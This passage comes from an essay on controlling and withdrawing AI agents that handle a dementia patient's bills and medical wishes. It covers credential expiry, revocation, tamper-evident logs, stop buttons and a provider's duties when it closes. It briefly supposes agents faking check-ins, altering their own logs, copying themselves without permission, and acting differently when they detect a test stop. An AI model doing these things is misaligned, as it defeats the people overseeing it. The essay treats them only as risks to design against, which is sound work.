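A stop order can fail to arrive, for example because a bank's connection is down or the provider doesn't know that a sub-agent exists. If every permission expires unless someone renews it, a missed order only delays the stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a scheme in which an organisation that never hears of a revocation still stops accepting the credential when it expires, so a revoked credential can work until its expiry date at the latest.

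Software can renew permissions very often. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes "heartbeat-bound" credentials, under which sub-agents lose their authority unless their supervising agent regularly proves it is still running. This limits the "zombie window", the time sub-agents can keep acting after their supervisor has stopped. If the proof is due every five minutes, the window is about five minutes, provided the clocks agree and nobody has stolen the supervisor's key.

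Those renewals show only that a program is still running, and a faulty program can keep running. Somebody also has to confirm from time to time that Mrs A. still wants the agent. Suppose she does this by pressing a button every Monday, and her agent's permission to pay bills lapses if she misses a week. If she misses 2% of weeks, each independently of the others, her chance of getting through a year without a miss is $0.98^{52}$, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one false stop is about 65%. If the permission lapses only after two misses in a row, that chance falls to about 2%, but an agent that goes wrong can run for up to two weeks after her last check-in instead of one.

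This looks like a very good trade-off, but only if the misses are independent. Suppose instead that Mrs A. never forgets, but spends three weeks in hospital at random about once every three years. She still misses about 2% of weeks on average.

| Misses in a row before the permission lapses | Longest the agent runs after her last check-in | Chance of a false stop in a year, if misses are independent | The same chance, if all misses come from hospital stays |
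|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 65% | 28% |
| 2 | 2 weeks | 2% | 28% |
| 3 | 3 weeks | 0.04% | 28% |
| 4 | 4 weeks | Under 0.01% | Close to 0 |

A provider that measured only her average rate of misses would set the cutoff at two misses, expecting a false stop once in fifty years, but would get one about every three years. Each would happen while she was in hospital, unable to open her post, and perhaps while a ward was trying to find out what treatment she would accept. Requiring four misses would avoid this but would let a faulty agent run for a month.

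It would be better to find out why she missed a check-in. Somebody could phone her the same day and, if she didn't answer, visit the flat or ask the local hospital. If misses are independent and this resolved nine out of ten before anything lapsed, even the strictest rule would have only about a 10% chance of a false stop in a year. The call could easily matter more than the agent, because she may have missed the check-in after falling in the bathroom.

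If the person is in hospital, the ward could ask the provider to extend the agent's permission. A thief who controlled the agent could make the same request, so the provider should call the ward back on its published number and extend the permission only for existing payments.

A check-in also shows only that somebody pressed a button. Mrs A. may press it every Monday out of habit, just as people who see many confirmation prompts begin to approve them without reading. The carer who takes her cash may press it for her. If the agent itself ran the check-in, it could report a press that never happened, so the button needs its own connection to the provider.

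### Stopping or continuing by default

The weekly permission stops by default because it lapses unless someone renews it. Many trains also stop by default when the driver lets go of a handle, which is sensible because a stationary train is usually safe, but leaving a benefits claim unattended can be harmful. An agent that continues by default keeps its powers until somebody withdraws them, so it depends on someone noticing a fault, and Mrs A. may not notice.

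Each of the agent's powers should have its own default for when the person stops responding. Whether a power continues or stops should depend on what the agent could do with it while she is silent, and on what she would lose without it. A single default for the whole agent would leave her fully exposed either to the agent acting without her oversight or to the loss of its help.

| Power | After a missed check-in | Reason |
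|---|---|---|
| Adding payees or moving savings | Stops at once | One bad transfer could be permanent, and few good ones are urgent |
| Other spending, such as shopping | Continues under a lower limit, then stops | She needs food, but not a new sofa |
| Rent and heating, to known payees | Continues through a simple program outside the agent | The possible loss is small and eviction is not |
| Showing a hospital her recorded treatment wishes | Continues, read-only | She may be silent because she is the patient |
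| Changing that record, or answering a medical question it doesn't cover | Stops until a person takes over | Nobody can check the answer with her |
| Reminders | Continue until she turns them off | A needless reminder does little harm |

The agent's power to speak for Mrs A. about her medical care is the hardest to set a cutoff for. If the power ended whenever she fell silent, the ward would lose access to her wishes when it needed them, but if it continued in full, a faulty agent could speak for her while she was unconscious and nobody could contradict it. Separating the power to share a record of her wishes from the power to interpret it solves most of this problem. A dated record that nobody can alter is useful evidence even if the agent that collected it has since failed. Interpreting that record for a new situation is close to deciding for her, so the agent should lose that ability as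 soon as she can no longer object.

Reminders about medicines should continue only if a pharmacist or nurse can correct the list. Otherwise, the agent could make someone ill by telling them every morning to take a tablet that their doctor has stopped.

Anything that continues by default also needs an end date. Otherwise the agent could keep paying her rent for months after her death. A yearly visit from somebody who sees her in person would be enough to renew the low-risk powers. If nobody has visited, the provider should alert whoever runs the fallback some weeks before anything lapses, because a lapse without warning would be another false stop.

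### Revoking credentials down the chain

When a thief has control of the agent, waiting for a permission to expire is too slow. The provider has to revoke credentials at once, which is much easier if the agent never held them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which a separate program, the custodian, keeps the passwords and keys. The agent requests an operation, and the custodian carries it out if the permission covers it. To stop Mrs A.'s agent from paying anyone, the provider tells the custodian to refuse its requests. The agent's memory contains no key that the agent or a thief could copy. But if the custodian breaks down, every customer's payments stop, which is another reason to keep the rent outside this system.

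If Mrs A.'s agent started a sub-agent to fill in her benefits form, cancelling the agent's credential should also cancel any authority the sub-agent derived from it. This is simple when each sub-agent has a single source of authority. *VERA* (2026) covers sub-agents with two sources, such as a task agent authorised by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If a benefits adviser's software had also authorised Mrs A.'s sub-agent, *VERA* would let the sub-agent keep its access after the provider cut the link from her main agent, as long as one independent line of authority remained valid.

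This lets properly authorised work continue, and it might save her claim. It is the wrong result if the sub-agent itself is suspect, so the provider has to be able to revoke a sub-agent directly, along with every link to it. The provider also has to check that the second line of authority is independent. If the adviser's software accepted the sub-agent only because Mrs A.'s main agent vouched for it, that authority still depends on the main agent. Cancelling everything below the main agent avoids that question, but it stops agents that other people share and, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* notes, can still miss a message or reservation that has already left the chain.

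Revocation also fails to stop a copy that an agent has made of itself without permission, because the copy holds no credential derived from the original's. *Law at the Speed of AI* relies on other organisations to refuse any agent that can't show valid authority. A large bank might do that, but a letting agency with a web form and a shared inbox probably wouldn't, and an agent that has learned Mrs A.'s password could log in as her. The provider therefore has to help her change any password that the agent has seen. This requires a person to sit with her, because she also has to be able to use the new one.

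Standards for reliably cutting off an agent are unsettled. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites several internet drafts on delegating authority to agents and on revoking tokens across services.

### Telling the bank and the offices

Until outsiders hear of a revocation, the agent's apparent authority can still bind Mrs A. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 English case where a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he remained bound to a trader who had dealt with the agent before and had no notice of the change.

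The paper suggests that contracts could treat a revocation as notice from the moment a shared registry records it. Organisations that haven't signed such a contract would be bound only if a statute required it. Until then, the provider needs an up-to-date list of everyone who holds an instruction from the agent, and somebody has to contact them. For Mrs A., the list would include her bank, landlord, energy supplier, benefits office and surgery. The provider should add each new contact as the agent makes it, because nobody will be able to reconstruct the list in an emergency.

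The notice has to specify what remains valid as well as what has ended. A bank that reads "the agent's authority has ended" may cancel the standing order for the rent along with everything else. It would be safer to tell the bank to refuse new instructions from the agent, keep paying the landlord under Mrs A.'s own mandate, and confirm both in writing.

If the provider fails to stop an agent that ignores a revocation, the bank could still refuse to deal with it, because the right to delegate that Zhang and Xu defend doesn't protect such an agent.

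### Logs, rehearsals and restarting

After a cutoff, someone has to work out what the agent did, but a faulty or captured agent could alter the record of its own actions. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose an append-only log, which lets programs add entries but not remove them. Each entry carries a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so changing an old entry invalidates every code that follows. They propose the log for large markets of agents trading with each other, but the method also suits a single household. Whoever controls the whole log could still recompute all the codes, so an outside body should regularly save a copy of the latest one.

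Mrs A.'s log should cover payments, messages sent, changes to her treatment wishes, and stops, but it doesn't need a transcript of her everyday conversations at home. For each stop, it should show when the agent's authority ended and when the agent last acted. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording both times because the gap between them measures how well the cutoff worked. I would also record when the fallback made its first payment, since nobody currently counts the damage from false stops.

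A cutoff that nobody has tested may not work when it's needed. After telling Mrs A., the provider could rehearse hers in a quiet week by blocking the agent for an hour. It would check that the custodian refuses a test payment, that the simple program could pay the rent, and that the agent can resume without asking her for permissions she can't give. Even if twelve monthly rehearsals in one home all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row, so providers have to combine results from many similar homes. An agent might still behave differently when it can tell that a stop is a rehearsal, but this matters much less if the stop doesn't depend on the agent's help.

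Restarting an agent needs as much care as stopping it. Tomašev and colleagues call for tiered halts, from slowing down particular agents to a general pause, with full operation resuming only once somebody has classified the fault and, if necessary, contained it. They also call for safe ways to resume when the interruption was unwarranted. When the agent acts for a dependent person, there should be a separate, fast way to reverse an unwarranted halt. If the £400 payment turns out to have gone to her roofer, three weeks of paperwork before the agent can restart would do more damage than the original suspicion.

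Restoring an agent from a backup can also restore its old permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* includes protection against this kind of replay, so that returning to an earlier version doesn't restore withdrawn authority. An agent that resumes with an old memory may also repeat work, such as paying a heating bill that a clerk already paid during the stop. Somebody should therefore check its open tasks against the bank's records before restoring any permissions. Reminders should come back first, then payments to known payees, and payments to new payees only after the agent has run for a few weeks without trouble.

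### A switch she can use

Even if all of this works, Mrs A. can't stop her agent herself unless she can find, understand and reach the control. If it is in an app's settings menu and she has no smartphone, only other people can stop the agent. A spoken command is better, but it can fail if a stroke has made her speech hard to recognise, or if she is in the bedroom and the smart speaker is in the kitchen.

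Some developers have rules against the opposite fault, an agent that keeps its user from closing it. Huawei's policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process. That rule helps only people who know what the back key does. Mrs A. would do better with a large button on the kitchen wall and another on a cord round her neck, both marked STOP. Pressing either should silence the speaker immediately, even if the broadband is down, and signal the provider to block the agent's actions. If the button loses its connection for more than a few minutes, the provider should freeze new payees until it returns, because her press might not get through. The heating payments can continue, since broadband fails too often for an outage to justify turning off her heat.

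The person also has to know what the stop button does. Some people will press it because they want quiet, so it needs a separate volume control beside it. After a stop, a recorded human voice could tell the person that the helper is off and their rent will still be paid. The recording should come from the button unit, since the agent is supposed to be silent. A lamp could stay lit while the agent is running.

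People with dementia often find new devices hard to learn, so it is best to install the button while she can still get used to it. The Monday check-in could use a green button on the same panel, next to the red one, so that she has a reason to go to it every week. Every few months, a visitor could ask her to switch the agent off and watch what she does. If she looks for the button in the wrong room, the visitor can move it. If she no longer connects the button with the agent's voice, moving it won't help, and the provider should stop counting her as someone who can switch the agent off. The agent should then lose the powers that depended on her being able to do so, beginning with new payees, until another person takes over watching it.

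## Whether withdrawing an agent is a harm or an end to help

Suppose Mrs A.'s provider is losing money and announces on February 20 that it will close on March 1. Her agent is working perfectly. Her benefits form is due in mid-March, and only the agent is keeping track of it. The provider can say that it helped her for several years and is now stopping, as anyone who gives help may. Someone speaking for Mrs A. could answer that the provider is about to make her lose her flat. If closing only ends a service, the provider owes her little beyond a refund, but if it harms her, the provider needs a good reason and has to limit the damage.

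No court seems to have decided whether withdrawing an AI agent is a harm or an end to help. The philosophy on this question is about rescuers and life support, and the existing rules govern rescuers, doctors and lawyers, so both apply to her agent only by analogy.

### The argument from reliance

The case against closing so suddenly has four premises:

1. The provider invited Mrs A. to rely on the agent.
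2. Because she relied on it, she gave up other protection or never arranged any.
3. Sudden withdrawal therefore leaves her worse off than if nobody had ever offered her the agent.
4. Anyone who knowingly creates this kind of dependence must take reasonable care in ending it.

If all four are true, the provider may still close, but it has to do more than send an email she will not understand.

A provider can invite reliance through an agent's design as well as through advertising. Erickson argues that a company takes on responsibilities when it designs a system to seem like an attentive and competent adviser. An agent that answers "leave it with me" whenever Mrs A. shows it a letter is inviting her to stop dealing with letters, regardless of the terms of service. The provider of a general-purpose product has a better defence, because it may never have intended anyone to use the product to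 claim benefits. But that defence weakens each year the provider takes her subscription while its logs show the agent filing the form. A provider that doesn't want the responsibility can have the agent decline to file benefits claims, and explain why while she can still make other arrangements.

Mrs A. had no relatives to turn away, but when she set up the agent she had the capacity to sign a durable power of attorney naming a solicitor, and she may not have it now. The agent's work also hid her need from people who might have stepped in. Because her form arrived on time every spring, nobody at the benefits office had a reason to ask how she was managing. LawShelf's *Aid In Emergency*, a page on a legal teaching site, gives the example of a man lying on a pavement with two broken legs, in full view of pedestrians, until a rescuer drags him into an empty building. If the rescuer then leaves,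 no passer-by will see the man.

It would be hard to prove that a vulnerable person gave anything up by relying on an agent, since many people never appoint anyone to act for them, with or without an agent. Studies of companion apps that closed don't help settle this, because their users did not rely on the apps for tasks such as paying the rent.

Whether sudden withdrawal leaves a user with dementia worse off depends on what her situation is compared with. The premise rightly compares it with how she would be living now if nobody had offered her the agent, which depends on what she would have done instead. Comparing it with the day before the withdrawal is not enough to show harm, because almost any withdrawal would leave her worse off by that measure, and so would the end of a free trial. Comparing it with the day she set up the agent is unfair to the provider, because her dementia has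 advanced since then and the provider did not cause it.

Suppose losing the flat counts as a loss of 100, and that without the agent there was a 40% chance she would have arranged another way to have her rent paid today. Her expected loss without the agent would then be 60. If sudden withdrawal makes losing the flat certain, her loss is 100, so having had the agent leaves her 40 worse off from now on. It doesn't seem a good defence for the provider to say that the agent more than made up for this by being worth 10 a year to her for five years, since looking after a house for years doesn't entitle a plumber to flood it on his last visit.

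If she would certainly not have arranged anything, her expected loss without the agent would also be 100, and the premise is false. The argument from reliance therefore gives more protection to people who once had alternatives than to people who never had any. This is uncomfortable, because people whom nobody else would have helped need notice at least as much.

The claim about reasonable care is a moral one and needs its own support. Some support comes from how people judge someone who can still stop her own past act from doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses a woman who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who is about to drink from it. Normally, someone who can rescue either one person or five should rescue the five. But the philosopher Nathan Hanna thinks she must warn the man even if she could use the time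 to save five strangers from drowning.

A provider that invited Mrs A. to rely on its agent and then withdraws it without telling anyone is in a somewhat similar position to the poisoner, because its earlier conduct will be part of the reason for her loss. But offering her an agent was not wrong from the start, as poisoning a teapot was, so the provider's duty to warn her is probably weaker than the poisoner's, though stronger than a stranger's.

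### Goodin on dependence

A different argument covers people who never had an alternative. Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, argues that people have special responsibilities to their families, friends and clients because those others are vulnerable to them. The usual explanation is that people took these responsibilities on, as they do when they make a promise.

*The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog essay on Goodin's book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, explains that a person is always vulnerable to someone in particular and with respect to something in particular. The harm can come from neglect as well as from an attack. Goodin also stresses the other party's "special ability to help", which explains why the duty falls on that party. On February 20, Mrs A.'s provider is the only party that has the benefits papers, knows the deadline and has the means to file. On this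 view, the provider has a duty to protect her claim even if she would have had no help without the agent.

The principle may cover too much, since any bank clerk who notices that Mrs A. is confused also has some power over what happens to her. Goodin accepts wide duties of this kind and uses the principle to defend the welfare state. In *Defending the Welfare State* (Obler and Goodin 1986), an exchange between the two, Jeffrey Obler disputes that responsibility for needy strangers has the same source as responsibility for one's family. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, from the same blog, suggests that Goodin overstates his case. Vulnerability may explain why people like Mrs A. have a claim to protection without explaining why a particular company must provide it.

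A mixed account seems best for an AI agent. The invitation and monthly fee explain why the duty falls on the provider and not on the bank clerk, and her dependence explains what the duty includes. Short notice would be enough if she could easily move to another service, but she can't, so somebody has to make the move for her.

Goodin's view also implies that the provider's special responsibility for the form ends once a benefits adviser has the papers and has agreed to file it, because Mrs A. then no longer depends on the provider for it. Notice alone doesn't end that responsibility, since she could be just as dependent on the provider after a year's notice as she was before.

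### McMahan on taking away a safety net

Most people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so a provider would like to say that it only allows Mrs A. to lose her flat. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* recounts a similar case from Warren Quinn. A man usually fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He has allowed the death but has not killed anyone. However, he only stayed away, whereas a provider that closes its service has to switch something off.

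McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, examines cases in which someone removes help that is already in place. In one case, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, McMahan thinks the firefighter lets the jumper die. He draws the same contrast between an enemy who sneaks into a hospital to turn off a respirator and a doctor who turns it off with official approval.

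On McMahan's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a person who removes protection merely allows harm only if they also provided the protection and it either needs something further from them or has not yet begun to work. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (Persson and Savulescu, 2005) adds two details from his writings. A machine that runs by itself still needs something from its provider if it uses the provider's resources, and someone who acts on the provider's behalf counts as the provider. These cases concern deaths, but the same tests can be applied to the loss of a home.

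| Who acts | What they take away | Result on McMahan's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The provider closes its service | An agent that runs on the provider's own servers | Allowing harm |
| The provider abandons a half-finished benefits form | Its own help, which has not begun to work | Allowing harm |
| The provider cancels the standing order for the rent as it leaves | A payment that would have continued without the provider, from Mrs A.'s money | Doing harm |
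| A thief or saboteur disables the agent | Somebody else's help | Doing harm |
| The bank locks the agent out | The use of its own system, but also her access to her own money | Unclear |
| A government orders the service to close | Somebody else's help | Doing harm, unless the government supplied the agent |

A provider could therefore both do harm and allow it. Switching off its servers allows harm by ending help it was still giving. Cancelling the standing order is more like doing harm, because the order already protected her without the provider's help. Deleting the only record of her treatment wishes is probably also worse than switching off the servers, since Woollard suggests that someone who removes protection belonging to the victim does harm. So a provider that is closing down may stop its own work, but it must leave in place whatever already works without it and return whatever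 is hers.

A shutdown ordered by a government needs more careful analysis, because the company's own staff carry it out. McMahan says that a doctor who disconnects life support at the request of the person providing it acts for that provider. By the same reasoning, a company that obeys a government order acts for the government. The government therefore needs a stronger reason to order a shutdown than the company would need to shut down voluntarily, and evidence that the agents are dangerous could be such a reason. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, American users lost access too, although the government's order didn't cover them. It is hard to say whether the government or the company withdrew the service from those users.

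Persson and Savulescu object that McMahan has built a moral judgement into his tests. Whether a machine still needs its provider depends on whose resources it uses, and that depends on who has the right to use them. They suspect that McMahan classifies some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. If so, he can't use the classification to show that the withdrawals are permissible.

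Persson and Savulescu hold that people let something happen when they leave things as they would have been if they had made no decision. On this account, a provider that switches off a running server would cause Mrs A.'s loss, while one that lets its hosting contract run out might only allow it. Her speaker would go silent either way. This isn't a problem for Persson and Savulescu, since they deny that the distinction between causing and allowing matters morally.

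They also describe a life-prolonging drug to which the patient's body adapts, so that stopping it suddenly causes a fatal shock. They count stopping the drug as killing, because it creates a new cause of death. An agent can create a new danger in a similar way. If Mrs A. gave up her weekly pill box for the agent's spoken reminders, she may now miss doses that she would have taken had she never owned the agent. To avoid this, the provider could run the reminders alongside the pill box for a few weeks before it closes.

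Even a withdrawal that only allows harm can be seriously wrong. Woollard imagines a man who takes his own net from under a falling person because the fire might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call that murder, but they wouldn't say the same if he had never put the net there. McMahan holds that a mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die, and that this is wrong because she has a duty to feed it. A company that shuts down household agents overnight to free its servers for a more profitable product seems closer to the man who saves his net than to the firefighter.

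Some philosophers distinguish removing protection from both doing harm and allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid removing a barrier to it, and more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm. Timothy Hall thinks much depends on who has a right to the resource. His approach probably suits AI agents best, since the server time belongs to the provider, while the money and the treatment record belong to Mrs A.

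McMahan ends his article by doubting the whole distinction. He finds it hard to believe that the way someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome. For Mrs A., whether stopping her agent counts as a harm or an end to help affects how good a reason someone needs for stopping it. In either case the provider must warn someone, since a warning takes so little effort and could save her home.

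### The law on abandoning a rescue

American law generally doesn't require people to help a stranger, even when they can see that he needs it, but this changes once they start helping. Section 324 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law from the 1960s, covers someone who takes charge of a helpless person without a duty to do so. The rescuer must take reasonable care while the person is in his charge. He is also liable for bodily harm if he leaves the person worse off, by stopping, than when he took charge.

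That comparison favors Mrs A. more than the one in the argument from reliance, because she could still pay her own rent on the day she set up the agent. But the section probably doesn't cover her. She wasn't helpless when she set it up, it isn't clear that a company paying bills from a distance has taken charge of anyone, and eviction is not a bodily harm.

Section 323 fits a paid service better. In *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, a Kansas court said the rule applies to people who undertake, free or for payment, services that they should recognise as necessary for someone's protection. They are liable for physical harm if their lack of care increases the risk, or if the person suffers the harm because she relied on them. The official comments treat someone as worse off if she passed up other help because she relied on this service. They also allow a volunteer who has not made things worse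 to stop for any reason, even a whim. If Mrs A.'s heating failed after a careless withdrawal and she became ill, she might have a claim, but losing her benefits would not be enough.

According to LawShelf, some states require a rescuer to finish what he started, while others let him stop at any time if the person is no worse off than without his help. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, if the person is in imminent peril of serious physical harm, even a rescuer who has not made things worse must take reasonable care about that peril before he leaves.

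The Michigan case *Farwell v. Keaton* shows how little might have been enough. A group of boys beat Richard Farwell badly while he was out with his friend David Siegrist. Siegrist put ice on his head and drove him around for a while, then left him unconscious in the car outside his grandparents' house and went home. Farwell died three days later. A jury awarded $15,000, but an appeal court overturned the award because it found that Siegrist had not taken on a duty to get help. The state's supreme court restored it in 1976. Siegrist could have helped without treating the injury himself, by knocking on the grandparents' door. Similarly, a provider that can't go on serving Mrs A. can usually still tell someone who can help her.

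### How doctors and lawyers have to leave

Professional rules are stricter than the law of rescue, and they apply even when the client isn't helpless. The American Medical Association's rule is Opinion 1.1.5 in its Code of Medical Ethics, and the American Bar Association's is Model Rule 1.16, which states adopt in their own versions.

| | Notice | Timing | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 324, rescuers | No separate requirement | At any time, unless stopping leaves the person worse off than when the rescuer took charge | No separate requirement, though handing the person to other helpers is the obvious way to avoid liability |
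| Opinion 1.1.5, doctors | To the patient or an authorised decision-maker | Far enough ahead for the patient to find another doctor | The doctor helps with it when appropriate |
| Model Rule 1.16, lawyers | Reasonable notice to the client, and to the court where the law requires it | Enough time to hire another lawyer; a court can order the lawyer to stay | The lawyer hands over the client's papers and property and refunds unearned fees |

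Both professional rules base the length of notice on how long the client needs to find a replacement, which suits Mrs A. better than a fixed number of days. Suppose it takes eight weeks on average to find someone who can take over her bills, and that the chance of success is the same every week. About 61% of people like her would still have nobody after four weeks' notice, 37% after eight weeks and 5% after 24 weeks. A provider can't wait indefinitely for every user to find someone, but it could set an ordinary notice period of three months and pay for a simple program to cover rent and heating for those who still have no one.

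Under the doctors' rule, notice may also go to an authorised decision-maker if the patient can't use it herself. A provider could ask every user at the start to name someone to receive it. Mrs A. might have named nobody, but the provider would then have known that her case needed a longer handover. Doctors should also warn new patients about anything likely to interrupt their care. The equivalent for a provider would be to tell Mrs A. when she signs up that it has funding for only eighteen months.

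Lawyers may withdraw without giving a reason if this does the client no material harm. Otherwise they need a reason, such as the client's failure to pay after a warning or an unreasonable financial burden on the lawyer. In either case, they must take the same steps to protect the client when they leave. A provider of agents could accept a similar rule that lets it close for commercial reasons but requires it to hand over the benefits papers whatever its reason for closing.

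Professional regulators can discipline a doctor or lawyer who ignores these rules, and there is normally another doctor or lawyer to take the case. Neither is true of AI agents, so applying the rules to them would require a law or an enforceable contract, and for a while there may be no other provider willing to take on Mrs A.

### Objections, and what remains of the duty

Such a duty might deter companies from serving vulnerable people at all. If a proper handover takes ten hours of staff time at £30 an hour, a user who stays for five years would have to pay £5 a month to cover it. That would be noticeable on top of a cheap subscription but hardly prohibitive. Erickson answers a similar worry about fiduciary duties: law firms and medical practices could have called their own duties infeasible, yet they still operate. They also charge much more per client, so the comparison proves only that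 such duties are workable.

Instead of leaving the market openly, a provider could forbid people with dementia to use its agent and go on serving everyone who doesn't mention a diagnosis. Mrs A. would then be just as dependent on the agent but get no handover. To prevent this, the duty should cover any dependence the provider could easily have discovered, for instance by asking once a year whether anyone else could take over the user's bills. Deterrence is a better reason for asking less of volunteers. A student who writes a free bill-paying program for a neighbour should warn her before he stops and give her the list of payees, but he shouldn't have to pay for a replacement.

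Companies will also say that users accepted the terms, which typically let a provider close an account or a service when it likes. Goodin's answer, quoted in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, is that responsibilities to dependent people "precede and constrain any bargain" about rights and duties. Someone who gives consent more weight can still doubt that Mrs A.'s consent settles the question. She agreed to the terms when she could have replaced the agent in an afternoon. If the provider used the same clause now, she could lose her home, and she never really agreed to that risk.

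Clear terms make some difference. If a company sells a three-month trial, reminds users of the end date and has the agent refuse any task that would run past that date, the company has hardly invited anyone to rely on the agent for longer. Terms can also fix the price and the list of tasks. They shouldn't be able to remove the company's duties to notify somebody who can act and to return the user's records.

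A bankrupt firm like Moxie's maker is a harder case, because it can't pay for three months of anything. Blaming it for that seems unfair, and *The Vulnerability Principle* accepts that someone who is unable to help may have an excuse. But the company could have prepared while it still had money. If it had 10,000 dependent users and each handover cost £300, it would need £3 million, either covered by insurance or held in a trust that its other creditors can't reach. Similarly, the American Bar Association's comments on diligence suggest that lawyers who practise alone may need a plan naming another lawyer to review their files and notify their clients if they die or become disabled.

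Even if the firm saved nothing, it can still meet part of its duty on its last day by sending each user's open deadlines to someone who can act on them, exporting the records and leaving the standing orders in place. Whoever winds up the company should put this work ahead of selling the servers. The remaining cost will fall on public services. This is consistent with Goodin's view of the welfare state, which he defends partly because he thinks that it, unlike help from individuals, can meet the conditions for a morally acceptable kind of dependence.

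A provider has to withdraw a dangerous agent, such as the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, without even a day's notice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that ending AI companions is often essential, and that the harm comes from cutting people off without helping them through the change. Under Rule 1.16, a lawyer must likewise withdraw if continuing would break the law, but still has to take whatever steps are reasonably practicable to protect the client. Someone else may have to provide the remaining help, as when a surgeon falls ill during an operation and another has to close the wound.

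In these cases, the notice comes after the stop and the transfer has to happen the same day. The provider can do this only if it has already prepared a fallback, so the danger doesn't excuse a provider that never made one. If a government orders the stop, it should normally share the cost of the fallback, because it is taking away help that somebody else was giving. If the danger came from the provider's own carelessness, the provider should pay the full cost.

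## People left without a representative

When a provider closes Mrs A.'s agent, a simple program can pay her rent and a benefits adviser can file her form. Finding someone to speak for her in hospital is much harder. An unrepresented person lacks capacity for a decision and has no one with authority to make it for them. Most research on unrepresented people concerns patients in American hospitals. Work on AI agents that might speak for them consists of little more than one workshop study, an early prediction program and a long argument among ethicists.

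### How people come to have nobody

*Using natural language processing to identify acute care patients* (Song, Topaz and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that nearly 65% of American adults have left no written instructions about their care, and that between 33% and 65% of adults in hospital lack capacity. Relatives or friends usually make decisions for patients who lack capacity. But some patients have outlived their families or fallen out with them, and others are homeless or arrive unconscious with no papers. A few only seem to have nobody because staff stopped searching before they found a friend. Mrs A. would also be left without a representative if her agent were shut down or withdrawn after she had lost the capacity to appoint anyone else.

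Nobody knows how many patients have no representative. Holland Kaplan's editorial in the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Ethics of Representing Unrepresented Patients* (2019) cites one study in which 16% of intensive care patients were unrepresented, and another in which unrepresented patients made up 5.5% of intensive care deaths. Song and colleagues point out that the 16% comes from a single unit in an urban public hospital in 2003 and 2004.

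Researchers sought a better count of unrepresented patients by running a program over the notes from 23,904 adult admissions to intensive care in Boston. The program searched for five social signs, such as living alone or having no advance directive. The notes for 81 admissions contained at least four of the five, and only eight of those had no contrary sign, such as mention of a husband. When the researchers read those eight patients' notes themselves, all eight seemed to be unrepresented.

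That is one admission in 3,000, compared with one in six in the older study. I would not use either as a national rate. A public hospital in a city probably treats more isolated people than most hospitals do, and a search that requires four written signs will miss patients with sparse notes. The program was also poor at recognising notes that recorded a failed attempt to find a relative.

Estimates of the number of patients without a representative in the United States range from 70,000 to 330,000, according to the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Report of the Working Group on Alternatives to Guardianship* (2025). *Current situation of the hospitalization of persons without family in Japan* cites a figure that about 3% of American nursing home residents have nobody to represent them. For *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Unrepresented Adults Admitted to Korean Hospital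 Settings* (2023), Kim, Choi and colleagues interviewed 37 staff at 22 hospitals in South Korea, who thought the number of such patients was small but higher in public hospitals than in private ones.

### What hospitals and courts do

Under the AMA Code of Medical Ethics, doctors should first look for the person the patient appointed, and then a relative or close friend. That representative should decide as the patient would have decided, a standard lawyers call substituted judgment. If nobody can infer what the patient would have wanted, the representative should choose what is best for the patient, weighing the pain, the likely benefit and the patient's quality of life as the patient experiences it. When there is no representative, the doctor should consult an ethics committee.

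In practice, doctors often make treatment decisions for unrepresented patients by themselves. Kaplan cites one hospital where they did so in 77% of intensive care cases involving such patients. She also cites evidence that doctors predict patients' wishes poorly and are more willing than the public to withdraw life support from the critically ill. Other hospitals lean towards continuing treatment. A nurse in *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions* describes treating unrepresented patients as "full code", which means attempting resuscitation, until staff find someone who knows them. Two patients with the same illness and the same wishes may therefore get opposite treatment.

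A court can appoint a guardian, but the appointment may take longer than the decision can wait. In Maryland, a hospital needs a guardian's consent for any non-emergency treatment. Hospitals in Baltimore routinely waited 50 to 70 days for a hearing, and one hospital elsewhere in the state waited 225 days for a guardian to be appointed. Many intensive care units consider moving a patient from a breathing tube to an opening in the neck after one or two weeks, because the tube does more damage the longer it stays in. A patient who needs a guardian to agree to this may wait months.

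Several states let a committee decide instead. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network proposes one with four members from the hospital and three from the community. At least two from each group would have to agree. The committee could consent to or refuse treatment, but could not discharge anyone. A court could authorise a single transaction needed for discharge, such as an application for Medicaid (public health insurance), without putting all the patient's property under a guardian.

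In England, if a patient lacks capacity and has no suitable friend or relative to consult, the Mental Capacity Act requires the health service to call in an independent advocate before serious treatment, unless it is urgent. The advocate finds out as much as possible about the patient's wishes, and the doctor must take the advocate's report into account but still makes the decision. A well-kept record from Mrs A.'s agent could serve a similar purpose.

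### Fifteen people train a proxy

Sim and colleagues conducted the only study of an AI agent in this role. Their 15 participants in Singapore were aged 41 to 68, and most had seen serious illness in themselves or their families. Six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

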